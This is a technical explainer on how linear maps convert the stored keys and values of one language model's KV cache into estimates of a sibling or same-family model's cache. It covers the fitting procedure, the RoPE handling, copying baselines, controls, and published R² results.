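# Linear maps between the internal representations of sibling language models

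## Background: sibling models, keys and values

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. To do this, the network computes long lists of numbers for every token, called its internal representations. Two networks compute different numbers for the same text, but if the networks are related, a fixed linear map can often turn a good part of one network's numbers into an estimate of the other's. The map is one matrix plus a constant offset, the same for every token and every text, and researchers fit it once on ordinary prose. Most of the research concerns the keys and values, the numbers that a model stores while it processes a prompt. The most closely related models are siblings, which are two models derived from the same base model.

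### Base models, fine-tunes and siblings

A developer trains a network with random initial weights on an enormous body of text, and the result is a base model, also called a pretrained model. Because this step is so expensive, most people who want a model for a particular purpose fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) defines fine-tuning as an operation that starts from existing weights and adjusts them to make the new training examples more probable. Some methods change every weight, while LoRA saves resources by training only small matrices that are added to the original weights. Either way, fine-tuning turns a single set of weights into a single new set, so repeated fine-tuning produces a family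 tree with the base model at its root.

Two models are siblings if they have the same architecture and size and either descend from the same base by fine-tuning or are successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one model. Ogawa and colleagues use the word only for models with the same immediate parent. The wider sense suits the study of stored keys and values better, because a chat model and its later update, like two chat models tuned from one base, have weights of the same shapes and a common starting point, and differ only in their later training.

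DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its update Flash-0731 are such a pair. According to *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026), the update came about three months after the April 2026 preview, kept its architecture and size, and differs only in further post-training (the stages of training that follow pretraining). A popular base model can have many descendants, and *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 for Qwen 2.5-7B. Some descend from it through merging, which averages the weights of several parent models, so the family does not form a tree.

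Sibling models can differ widely in how much further training they received after their shared base. Llemma was trained from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, which *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) puts at 37.5% of the original training budget. A light LoRA fine-tune of Llama 2 also counts as a sibling, though it involves far less training.

Models of different sizes that one developer releases together are a separate case. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B (14 and 32 billion parameters) are an example, and so are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, studied pairs of this kind. The members of such a family share a tokenizer, the main architectural choices and much of their pretraining data, but differ in architectural details, such as the number of layers, and in training recipe. The developer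 trains each one separately, or trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, which is distillation. Neither route gives the two a common set of starting weights, so they are same-family models and not siblings. (The word "family" is slippery: in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* it means the descendants of one base.)

Models trained separately by different developers have even less in common. They share no weights and usually differ in tokenizer, architecture and data mixture. Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their training started from independent random weights, even if both were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. By that definition, most pairs from the same family are independent, despite sharing a name. Some cases are borderline, such as Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta initialised by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, so the smaller model inherited weights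 from the larger.

Anyone comparing two models has to know how they are related, but the public record is not fully reliable. Ogawa and colleagues point out that stating a model's parent is optional on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and that nobody verifies the entry. Where the weights are public, a statistical test can often show whether two models are related. Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and identified all 69 related pairs.

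### One attention head

Keys and values belong to attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form that today's models still build on. A model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Every token arrives at the layer as a vector h, the layer input. A head multiplies h by three matrices that it learned in training:

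- query: q = hW_Q
- key: k = hW_K
- value: v = hW_V

To process a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it, and divides each result by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each result and dividing by the total. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a token's key helps determine how much its value contributes. For all tokens at once, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V.

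A toy head with two-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Let three tokens have layer inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let W_K map an input (a, b) to (2a, b), W_V map it to (3b, a), and W_Q map it to (a, −b). The query of the third token is then (1, −1). This example ignores position for now.

| Token | Key | Value | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.62 |
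| 2 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The output for the third token is 0.62 × (0, 1) + 0.07 × (3, 0) + 0.31 × (3, 1), or about (1.14, 0.93). A real layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and passes the result on. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer, with 64 entries in each key. Current models are far larger but use the same steps.

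### The KV cache

A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values do not change when more text follows. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache, which holds the keys and values of all tokens so far at every layer. To generate a new token, the model computes one new query, key and value per head (*SwiftKV*, 2024) and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

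Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. According to *BridgeKV* (2026), prefill requires a lot of computation, while decoding spends its time rereading the weights and the growing cache from memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a cache size of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to about 50 gigabytes for a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

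Most current models keep the cache smaller with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023, *GQA*). A map between two caches therefore has to reconstruct the shared key and value heads, which are fewer than the query heads.

The toy head ignored word order. Most current models supply it through rotary position embedding, or RoPE. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. If a query at position m turns by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, their dot product depends on position only through the difference (m − n)θ, so the head responds to how far apart two tokens are. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length. For example,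 turning the key (2, 0) by 90 degrees gives (0, 2). RoPE doesn't rotate values, but the cache stores keys after rotation, so the same content at positions 5 and 500 produces two different keys. A map fitted to rotated keys therefore has to handle position as well as content. Since the angle is known, Heo and colleagues undo the rotation before applying their map and restore it afterwards.

Some models store more than keys and values. For DeepSeek-V4, Tao and colleagues had to carry over compression states as well as attention states. Qwen3.8-27B has full attention in only some of its layers, and in others it keeps a different kind of running state, from a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Positions Are Not Facts*). For models like these, a map between keys and values covers only part of the stored state, and the rest has to be handled another way.

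### Why a cache normally serves one model

Serving systems already reuse caches through prefix caching. If many requests open with the same instructions, the system can run prefill on them once and keep the result. This works only if the text matches exactly from the first token through the end of the cached part and the model is the same. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) explains the difficulty of sharing a cache between models by distinguishing the cache's shape from its content. Two models with the same architecture and tokenizer always have caches of the same shape, so the second can load the first one's cache without any error, but the numbers in their caches will differ.

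The siblings' keys and values differ for two reasons. Training changed W_K and W_V, so even an identical layer input would give a different key and value. Training also changed the layers below, so above the bottom layers the inputs differ too, and the differences compound from layer to layer. A cache entry also depends on much more than its own token. Zhou and colleagues showed this with 600 short histories in which a later record changed an earlier fact. They hid the old record and then asked about the past. Qwen3-4B answered 74% of the historical questions correctly when the later tokens' stored states were left as they were, but 32.7% when those states were recomputed with the old record hidden and positions unchanged. The later states had been holding information from the hidden text. A cache passed from one model to another therefore reflects how the first model processed the whole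 passage.

The toy head can show how copying a cache unchanged goes wrong. Suppose a second model has the same head, except that the two coordinates of every key and query are swapped. Its keys are (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 2), and its query is (−1, 1). All three dot products are the same as before, so with its own cache it computes exactly what the first model computes. With the first model's keys, however, the products become −2, 1 and −1. The second token's share of the attention rises from 7% to 73%, and the output changes from (1.14, 0.93) to about (2.74, 0.27). The copied cache still holds all the information, but its coordinates are in the wrong order for the second model's queries. A linear map that swaps them back corrects the error completely.

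Swapping coordinates is an extreme case, chosen for easy arithmetic. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and seems more likely to shift the entries than to reorder them, which is a reason to expect sibling models to work better with each other's caches than unrelated models do.

### Two reasons to compare caches

One practical motive for mapping between sibling models is to avoid repeating computation. Many systems now run several fine-tunes that often process the same text. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues) gives the example of a coding model whose instructions and finished code a testing model must then process from the start. Similarly, a new version of a chatbot has to repeat prefill on every document that the old version had already cached. If the second model could reuse the first one's cache, it could skip most of that work and take much less time on long prompts.

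The other motive is to learn how models represent text. Liu and colleagues built their system on the hypothesis that two fine-tunes of one base model "should share similar understanding of the same input context". Tao and colleagues consider their results consistent with "a partially shared coordinate system" across checkpoints of the same family and architecture. Both claims are about what the numbers inside each model mean. A serving engineer only needs the second model to give good answers from the first model's cache, whether or not the numbers mean the same thing in both.

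The usual way to test such claims is to fit a map by ridge regression, a form of least squares, and report R², the share of the variation in the second model's keys and values that the map accounts for. In the toy pair, the score for the keys would be perfect, and the two heads do perform the same computation. But in any comparison both models have processed the same tokens, so a map could get a fair part of its score just from which word is at each position, something that two quite different models may both record. A map could also recover most of the variation in the keys but miss the small part that the attention weights depend on. A high R² therefore leaves open whether the two models represent text in the same way or have only processed the same words.

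## Theory: how the map is fitted and what shared ancestry predicts

An R² means little without knowing how researchers fitted the map and how well the second model would have done without one. Fitting the map takes a little linear algebra. How well the second model would do without it depends on how the two models are related.

### The fitting procedure

Heo and colleagues compute their maps from a formula, with no gradient training. The procedure works for siblings as well as for their same-family pairs, and Tao and colleagues adapted it to two pairs of sibling DeepSeek models. Call the model whose cache already exists the source, and the model that needs a cache the target. The steps are:

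1. Run both models, with their weights frozen, over the same text and save every token's keys and values. Heo and colleagues used 500 passages of 1,024 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, and kept every fourth token, about 128,000 in total.
2. Undo the RoPE rotation on both models' keys.
3. Pick one layer and head of the target. Put its vectors in the rows of a matrix Y, and the source's vectors for the same tokens in the rows of a matrix X. Keys and values get separate maps.
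4. Center the data by subtracting the average source vector X̄ from every row of X and the average target vector Ȳ from every row of Y.
5. Compute W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number.
6. Recover the offset, b = Ȳ − X̄W.
7. To convert a new cache, undo RoPE on the source's keys, multiply each by W, add b, and rotate the result by the target's own angle for that position.
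8. Score the map on text that played no part in the fit.

Step 5 is ridge regression, which finds the W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², the squared error summed over all tokens plus a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXW + λW = XᵀY, and solving for W gives the formula. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The penalty matters when some combination of source entries barely varies in the calibration text (the text used for fitting), because least squares can then put very large weights on what is mostly noise. If the squared values of the source data along a principal direction sum to s, ridge multiplies the least-squares weight there by s/(s + λ). Both groups set λ to 0.01, so a direction with s = 100 keeps 99.99% of its weight and a direction with s = 0.001 keeps 9%.

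Siblings have the same layers and heads, so the natural source for a head is the same head in the other model. Same-family models have no such one-to-one match, and Heo and colleagues gave their maps a much wider input. For each target layer, they ranked the source's layers by how well each one alone predicted it, then used all the heads from the best layers. They used 8 layers for Qwen3 14B to 32B and every layer for Ministral 3B to 8B. *CacheBridge* (Qu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the input to one head per selected layer, which made the map for the same Qwen3 pair eight times smaller. A wide map tends to score higher because it can use more of the source's state, but a high score from dozens of heads is no evidence that any one head corresponds to its counterpart.

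The kind of calibration text matters more than the amount. On Qwen3 14B to 32B, Heo and colleagues found that fitting on 50 passages gave accuracy within about 1.6 percentage points of fitting on 500, and that Wikipedia worked as well as FineWeb-Edu. Fitting on coding instructions lowered the score by 5.24 points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how an everyday text continues.

The score in step 8 is

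R² = 1 − Σ‖Y − Ŷ‖² / Σ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

where Y now holds the target's uncentered vectors on the new text, Ŷ the map's predictions and Ȳ their average, and the sums run over tokens. A perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting the average every time scores 0. There is no lower limit: on HellaSwag text, one of Heo and colleagues' same-family key maps fell to −7.81. The sums also lump all coordinates together, so the entries that vary most dominate the score.

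### Why RoPE has to come off first

In the toy pair of heads from the background section, the correct map swaps the two coordinates of a key, so the source key (2, 0) should become (0, 2). If the token's position rotates keys by a quarter turn, the target's cache should hold (−2, 0). Applying the swap to the rotated source key (0, 2) gives (2, 0), which points in the opposite direction. The same swap would be correct at position zero, where keys are not rotated.

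One matrix can be correct at every position only if it commutes with every RoPE rotation, meaning that mapping and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then mapping. Most matrices do not. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) makes the related point that applying an arbitrary linear map after RoPE generally makes attention scores depend on the tokens' absolute positions, not just the distance between them.

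In practice, the damage depends on text length. Heo and colleagues also fitted a map directly to rotated keys, again on Qwen3 14B to 32B, and its accuracy on short benchmarks was within noise of the standard version (77.70% against 78.09% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam). They object that such a map is tied to the 1,024 positions in its calibration text. When they instead fitted the map on unrotated keys and did not restore the rotation afterwards, MMLU accuracy dropped to 25.79%, about what guessing gives.

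Some models also normalise each key, rescaling it to a standard size, before rotating it. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) therefore distinguish raw keys, read straight from the projection, from keys read after normalisation and keys read after RoPE. Undoing RoPE on a stored key recovers only the normalised version. They argue that a linear map fits raw keys better, though an unmodified serving engine exposes only the stored keys. KV-Lingo, a method that *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) reimplements, maps the raw keys and then applies the target's own normalisation and RoPE. It uses a plain least-squares fit without an offset only as the starting point for gradient training.

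### Coordinates inside a head

Two separately trained models would need a map even if they had learned exactly the same thing, because the coordinates inside an attention head are partly arbitrary. Let W_O be the matrix that multiplies a head's output. Replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O, for any invertible matrix M, changes the stored values but not the model's output, because M and M⁻¹ cancel.

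The toy head had the values (0, 1), (3, 0) and (3, 1) and the output (1.14, 0.93). Let M turn each value (a, b) into (a, a + b). The values become (0, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4), and their weighted sum becomes (1.14, 2.07). The new W_O begins by subtracting the first entry from the second, which restores (1.14, 0.93). If this second model received the first model's values unchanged, the same subtraction would give (1.14, −0.21).

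Keys have much less freedom than values. Without RoPE, a matching change to the queries could cancel any invertible change to the keys. RoPE inserts a rotation between query and key that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the changes cancel only if they commute with that rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside some exceptional weight settings, the only freedom left on the key side besides reordering the heads is to rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates that RoPE rotates together. For a head with 128 entries per key, that leaves 128 free numbers on the key side, compared with 16,384 on the value side. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that under grouped-query attention, query heads that share a key head also share one set of these free numbers.

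The coordinate swap in the toy pair is a reflection, which is not a permitted change because under RoPE it would make the second head treat every distance as if it had the opposite sign. The two heads were equivalent only because the example ignored position.

Training from random weights gives each head an arbitrary M and puts the heads in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect separately trained models to be able to use each other's caches unchanged. But when Qu and colleagues tried each of the eight source heads in turn on Qwen3 14B to 32B, the head with the same index worked best. Separate training gives no reason for heads with the same index to match, so the two models may be more closely linked than their sizes suggest, though with eight heads the match could also be luck.

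Nothing obvious would make fine-tuning change the base model's coordinates. A step that only changes coordinates doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. But common optimisers rescale the gradient entry by entry, and weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights) penalises some coordinate systems more than others, so the coordinates could drift during a long fine-tune. A direct test would estimate M from the weights of two siblings and measure how far it is from the identity. The evidence so far is indirect, and comes mainly from updated models that work well on their predecessors' caches.

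### What differs between siblings

If siblings share coordinates, their keys still differ for the two reasons given in the background section. Let h_A be the input to some layer in model A, and let W_A be the matrix that one of its heads uses to make keys. Write model B's matrix as W_B = W_A + Δ and its layer input as h_B = h_A + δ. Before RoPE, model B's key is

k_B = (h_A + δ)(W_A + Δ) = k_A + h_AΔ + δW_B

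The first term is model A's key, which copying reproduces. The second comes from the change in this head's own weights, and the third comes from all the changes in the layers below. Values follow the same equation with their own matrices.

A map from k_A can recover the last two terms only to the extent that k_A predicts them linearly. The offset b absorbs any part that is the same for every token. The rest of h_AΔ is a linear function of h_A, but the map's input is k_A, which might hold 128 numbers where h_A holds several thousand. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exact condition for a matrix C to turn xA into xB for every input x, which is AC = B. Here that means Δ = W_A C, so each entry of h_AΔ must be a linear combination of the entries of k_A.

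Suppose the layer input has three entries (a, b, c) and the old key is (2a, b). If fine-tuning changes the key to (2a + 0.1b, b), a map can reproduce it exactly, because b is in the old key. If the new key is (2a + 0.1c, b), the map can recover c only to the extent that a and b predict it in ordinary text, because c is not in the old key. The entries of real layer inputs are strongly correlated, which makes this recovery easier. A wider source also helps, since enough heads together can determine most of h_A. *RISK-KV* (Wang, 2026) uses this within a single model. It estimates a layer's input from the keys and values of surrounding layers by ridge regression, then applies the layer's own projection to produce the missing cache. Both steps are affine, so they can be combined into one matrix and one offset.

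The last term, δW_B, is the least predictable because the layers below are nonlinear and δ for a given word varies with the passage before it. If fine-tuning taught the model to treat a word differently after an instruction, the change appears only in some passages, and a fixed matrix can reproduce it only if the old key already encoded whether the word followed an instruction.

LoRA siblings show how the two terms can compare. In LoRA, the change to a weight matrix is a product AB of two thin matrices, so a fine-tune's value is hW + hAB. *ForkKV* (2026) stores hW separately from the much smaller hA, which typically has 16 numbers to hW's 1,024. *LRAgent* (2026), a similar system for several LoRA fine-tunes of one base, relies on the observation that hW stays highly similar across fine-tunes that process the same context, even though their layer inputs differ. The adapters account for most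 of the remaining difference in the values. In those models, a head's own weight change therefore affected its values more than the change in its input did. This may not hold for siblings separated by months of post-training, in which every weight has changed.

### Copying as the baseline

Predicting the average is a very low bar for siblings, because the target can simply load the source's cache. The score for doing that is

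R²_copy = 1 − Σ‖Y − X‖² / Σ‖Y − Ȳ‖²

with X and Y uncentered. The numerator is the total size of h_AΔ + δW_B, or everything that differs between the siblings at that head.

A fitted map's R², reported alone, can overstate what the map adds to copying. Suppose copying has an R² of 0.96 and the map has an R² of 0.97. Copying leaves 4% of the variance unexplained and the map leaves 3%, so the map explains a quarter of what copying missed. In general, this share is (R²_map − R²_copy) / (1 − R²_copy).

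The toy values show the opposite case. The second model's values were (0, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4). Copying the first model's values gives an R²_copy of 1 − 18/10.67, or −0.69, while the right matrix scores 1. The two heads compute the same function, but copying does worse than guessing the average because they use different coordinates. Separately trained models that had learned similar things should show this combination of a low copying score and a high map score. For siblings, theory predicts that copying should already score high and that the map should improve on it only slightly.

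Fine-tuning may shift every key in a head by the same amount, so it also helps to score an intermediate version that copies the cache and adds a constant vector. If a map beats copying only because it corrects this shift, its matrix contributes nothing to the improvement.

### When a map does worse than copying

Copying is one of the maps the regression can fit, with W equal to the identity and b equal to zero. When the input has several source heads including the matching one, W can copy that head and give the others zero weight. Least squares therefore cannot do worse than copying on its own calibration text. Ridge can do slightly worse because it penalizes large weights. For a 128-entry head, the penalty on an identity matrix is 128λ, or 1.28 when λ is 0.01, and ridge's squared error, summed over the whole calibration text, can exceed copying's by at most that amount. Copying is also a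 special case of an orthogonal map, which can only rotate or reflect, so the best orthogonal map fits the calibration text at least as well as copying does, and unrestricted least squares fits it at least as well as the best orthogonal map.

If a map does worse than copying on new text, something went wrong between the fit and the test. One possible cause is an implementation error. Tao and colleagues checked for this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by running a cache through their conversion with the identity as the map. This reproduced the cache and the model's outputs exactly.

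A second possibility is that the map failed to generalise. Tao and colleagues calibrated on passages of 1,024 tokens, and in another pair of siblings, two versions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the resulting map fell well behind copying on prompts of 256,000 tokens and more. Ridge regression is not well suited to siblings in this respect, because its penalty pulls W towards zero. If new text varies in a direction that the calibration text hardly used, the map shrinks that part of the key, where copying would have passed it on intact. A small change fixes this. Penalising the distance from the identity, λ‖W − I‖², gives

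W = I + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Y − X)

which is the same regression applied to the difference between the two caches. Where the calibration text has nothing to offer, this version falls back on copying the deviation from the average.

The map may also have been fitted to the wrong objective. It minimises error in the keys and values, but the target uses them only through attention. Qu and colleagues varied the number of source heads on the Qwen3 14B to 32B pair and found the lowest key and value error with four or eight heads, but the highest HellaSwag accuracy with two (79.69% against 78.13%). That gap is only eight answers out of 512, so it is weak evidence on its own. Their remedy is to refit the value map to the target's attention output. This takes only another regularised regression, because holding the key map fixed also fixes the attention weights, which makes the head's output a linear function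 of the value map.

### Controls for a claim of shared structure

Five comparisons help to show how much of a map's score reflects a shared way of representing language.

- Copying. For siblings, R²_copy belongs next to every R², along with the version that adds a constant.
- Token identity alone. Replace the source's cache with a table that gives, for each word or word piece, the target's average key or value for it. In the first layer the input is just the token's embedding, so such a table would predict unrotated keys perfectly with no knowledge of the passage. Higher up it should still do well. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that a token's keys and values stay similar across contexts because its embedding persists through the layers. Kvedaras and Rasymas could even read token identities back out of the first layer's cache, and supplying them to the map raised recall of a planted fact from 0.09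 to 0.99 between two models with different architectures. Only what the map predicts beyond this table bears on context.
- Mismatched tokens. Pair each source vector with the target's vector for some other token, then fit and score as before. With random pairs, R² on new text should be about zero, and anything higher points to a leak between calibration and test data. A more informative version pairs two occurrences of the same word in different passages. The gap between that score and the real one measures how much the map carries over about the passage.
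- An untrained model. Random weights still turn tokens into vectors, so a map could score above zero without either model having learned anything in common. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* predicted one head's keys from another's within Llama 3.1 8B and got an average R² below 0.05 with random weights, against a median of about 0.5 after training. The low figure makes sense, because a random 128-dimensional slice of a 4,096-dimensional input captures about 3% of another. That experiment stayed inside one model and used a single source head, so a wide map between two models needs its own untrained comparison.
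- An unrelated model. Fit the same map between two models with the same architecture and tokenizer but independent starting weights. Kvedaras and Rasymas point to earlier findings that independently trained networks are nearly linearly compatible, so this score may be high. If it comes close to the siblings' score, then the map has picked up what language models trained on similar text have in common, and shared ancestry explains only the difference. The copying score should separate the two cases much more sharply, since only the siblings started from the same coordinates.

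## Regression studies: how much of the keys and values a linear map recovers

Most published R² scores for keys and values come from models of different sizes in one family, because the engineers who measure them want to transfer conversations between small and large models. None of the pairs in this section are known to be siblings. The scores show how well a linear map works between less closely related models, and how much of that success could be explained without any shared understanding of the text.

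### Qwen3 14B to 32B, layer by layer

Heo and colleagues first used ordinary least squares on FineWeb-Edu text to predict the keys and values of Qwen3 32B from those of Qwen3 14B. Each regression used the 128 numbers per token from one head in one layer of the 14B model to predict the same-numbered head in one layer of the 32B model. They did this for every combination of layers and averaged R² over the eight heads, which gave a grid with 40 rows for the 14B model's layers and 64 columns for the 32B model's. They made one grid for values, one for keys as the model stores them, and one for keys with RoPE undone.

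The high scores lie along the diagonal, so layers at a similar relative depth predict each other best. The highest score for unrotated keys was 0.81. For Qwen3 8B to 32B, the diagonal is blurrier and the highest score was 0.65. Heo and colleagues conclude that closer models have sharper diagonals, but the 8B and 14B models differ in width, depth and training, so two pairs are not enough to tell which difference matters. Undoing RoPE generally sharpened the diagonal, as theory predicts when one matrix has to work for every position.

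Lower scores away from the diagonal suggest that a map uses information specific to depth as well as word identity. If it used only word identity, the choice of source layer would matter little, because a token's identity survives in almost every layer's cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas tested this on several models with a linear map and a nearest-neighbour search through the vocabulary. From a single layer's cache, they typically recovered the exact token 50 to 80% of the time, and at least 20% of the time at the worst layer. Heo and colleagues give no figures for the cells off the diagonal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

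The R² for the best pair of source and target layers overstates the typical fit. When Heo and colleagues chose the best single source layer for each target layer, R² averaged 0.56 for keys and 0.32 for values across all target layers. Using more source layers raised both figures. In a separate test on nine target layers, they added source layers one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the joint fit. A single layer gave 66% of the all-layer R² for keys but only 42% for values, so values depend more on the extra layers. Six layers gave 92% for keys and 88% for values.

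Heo and colleagues label their averages by layer count as in-sample, meaning that they scored the maps on the same text they fitted them to. This inflates R², especially for maps with many inputs. A regression with p inputs and N tokens gets an in-sample R² of about p/N even if the inputs are pure noise. N here is about 128,000. One layer supplies 1,024 inputs (8 heads of 128 numbers), so the inflation is under 1%, but all 40 layers supply 40,960, enough for noise alone to give an R² of 0.32. The usual correction is adjusted R², which is 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1)/(N − p − 1). The last two columns of this table apply it to the published figures.

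| Source layers | Inputs | Key R² | Value R² | Key R², adjusted | Value R², adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 40 (all) | 40,960 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The correction is rough because it ignores the ridge penalty, which reduces overfitting, and the resemblance between tokens of the same passage, which makes overfitting worse. Still, it suggests that going from one layer to eight gives a real gain and that the other 32 layers add almost nothing. Heo and colleagues also report a key R² of 0.84 on the calibration text for two other same-family pairs, Llama 3.1 8B to 70B (20 source layers) and Ministral 3 3B to 8B (26 source layers). The correction lowers these to about 0.81 and 0.80.

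### KV-Lingo and its replication

Castin, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) fit one map per target layer in their method KV-Lingo, so all the heads in a layer share an input. Kvedaras and Rasymas replicated the method on Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B, another same-family pair. Their maps read one to three source layers, generally chosen by relative depth. They used raw keys, before normalisation and RoPE, and scored the fits on held-out chat conversations. The table shows their results beside the original ones, as Kvedaras and Rasymas quote them.

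| Direction | Key R², replication | Key R², original | Value R², replication | Value R², original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 4B | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| 4B to 8B | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.646 | 0.676 |

The replication's scores are 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the original's, perhaps because it used 0.55 million tokens for the fit instead of 2.8 million. These scores are firmer evidence than the in-sample figures for 14B to 32B because they are for unseen text. They also show that the map predicts the larger model's cache about as well as it predicts the smaller one's.

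Kvedaras and Rasymas also tested whether the map links each head to the same-numbered head in the other model. Same-numbered heads accounted for a 0.237 share of the prediction, nearly twice the 0.125 expected by chance with eight heads. This fits the earlier finding of Qu and colleagues that the same-numbered head worked best on Qwen3 14B to 32B. But most of the prediction still comes from other heads. The share should be much higher between siblings that have kept their base's head order, so it would be useful to publish it alongside R².

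These two models have caches of the same shape, with 36 layers of 8 key and value heads. Kvedaras and Rasymas could therefore have tested copying the cache unchanged, but they report no score for this.

### Predicting one head from another in the same model

An R² of 0.8 between two models would be more impressive if attention heads were hard to predict. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* shows that they are not. The study passed 150 samples of web text, about 30,000 tokens, through Llama 3.1 8B and predicted every head's keys from every other head in the same or an earlier layer. A single head explained a median of 57% of another head's variance. The three best predictors together reached an average R² of 0.71, and the five best reached 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, scores often exceeded 0.85. (The study's comparison with an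 untrained model puts the single-head median at about 0.50, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.)

Five heads of Llama 3.1 8B predict one of its other heads about as well as the 64 heads in eight layers of Qwen3 14B predict a head of Qwen3 32B. The models and texts differ, so the similarity of the two scores means little. But a critic can fairly conclude that keys vary mostly along a limited number of directions shared by many heads, so any source that tracks those directions will predict keys well.

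The within-model result does not account for the results between models, because heads in the same layer read the same layer input and two models never do. A map between models can work only if the two networks produce related layer inputs. The within-model result does show that a high R² may require only a fairly small set of broad features to match. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a particular head in one model does the same job as a particular head in the other.

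The predictability comes from training. The study followed OLMo-2 7B through its saved checkpoints and found that a head's best predictors were at first mostly in other layers. By 50,000 to 100,000 training steps, most were in its own layer. The study also proves a bound for random weights. If the layer input has m independent entries and a head has k numbers, the best linear map from one head to another leaves a squared error of at least k(m − k)/2 with very high probability. With m = 4,096 and k = 128, this limits R² to about 0.52, and the measured average was far lower.

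### Why keys are easier than values

Keys score higher than values in all of these fits between models. The gap for Qwen3 14B to 32B is 0.23 with one source layer and 0.14 with eight, and the gap for Qwen3 8B and 4B is about 0.15. A fitted matrix undoes any rearrangement of coordinates, so the gap cannot come from a model's greater freedom in arranging its value coordinates.

A better explanation is how much the heads of a layer overlap. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* measures this by adding up the ranks of the heads' projection matrices (the number of independent directions each matrix reads) and subtracting the rank of all the matrices joined together. Suppose one head reads entries a and b of the layer input and another reads b and c. Each matrix has rank 2 and the joined matrix has rank 3, so the overlap is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, which corresponds to the shared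 entry b. The first head's keys then partly predict the second's. If the heads read four different entries, the overlap is zero, and neither head's keys help predict the other's unless the entries are correlated.

In OLMo-2 7B, the overlap was below five directions per layer after 100 training steps. It then grew fastest for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values. Each value head therefore carries more information that neighbouring heads lack than a key or query head does. This would also explain why adding source layers improved Heo and colleagues' results for values so much.

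The study tested the difference on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing half of the heads with predictions from the rest. Replacing key heads lowered the average score on mathematics tests from 36.8% to 34.8%, and replacing value heads lowered it to 32.5%. These experiments were all done within single models. The explanation may also hold for pairs of models, but nobody has tested it there. The scoring may also contribute to the difference, if a few entries of a key vary far more than the others and dominate R².

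### How much comes from the words alone

The most useful control in these studies comes from a pair with unusual caches. Kimi-Linear-48B and Kimi-VL-A3B are models from one developer with different architectures, so they are not siblings. Their attention layers store one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token, from which the layer later computes its keys and values. Kvedaras and Rasymas predicted Kimi-VL's vectors from several kinds of input and scored the maps on conversations outside the fit:

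| Input to the map | R² |
|---|---|
| The token's embedding alone | 0.370 |
| The embedding and the nearest source layer | 0.782 |
| All seven source layers that store such vectors | 0.821 |
| All seven layers and the embedding | 0.834 |

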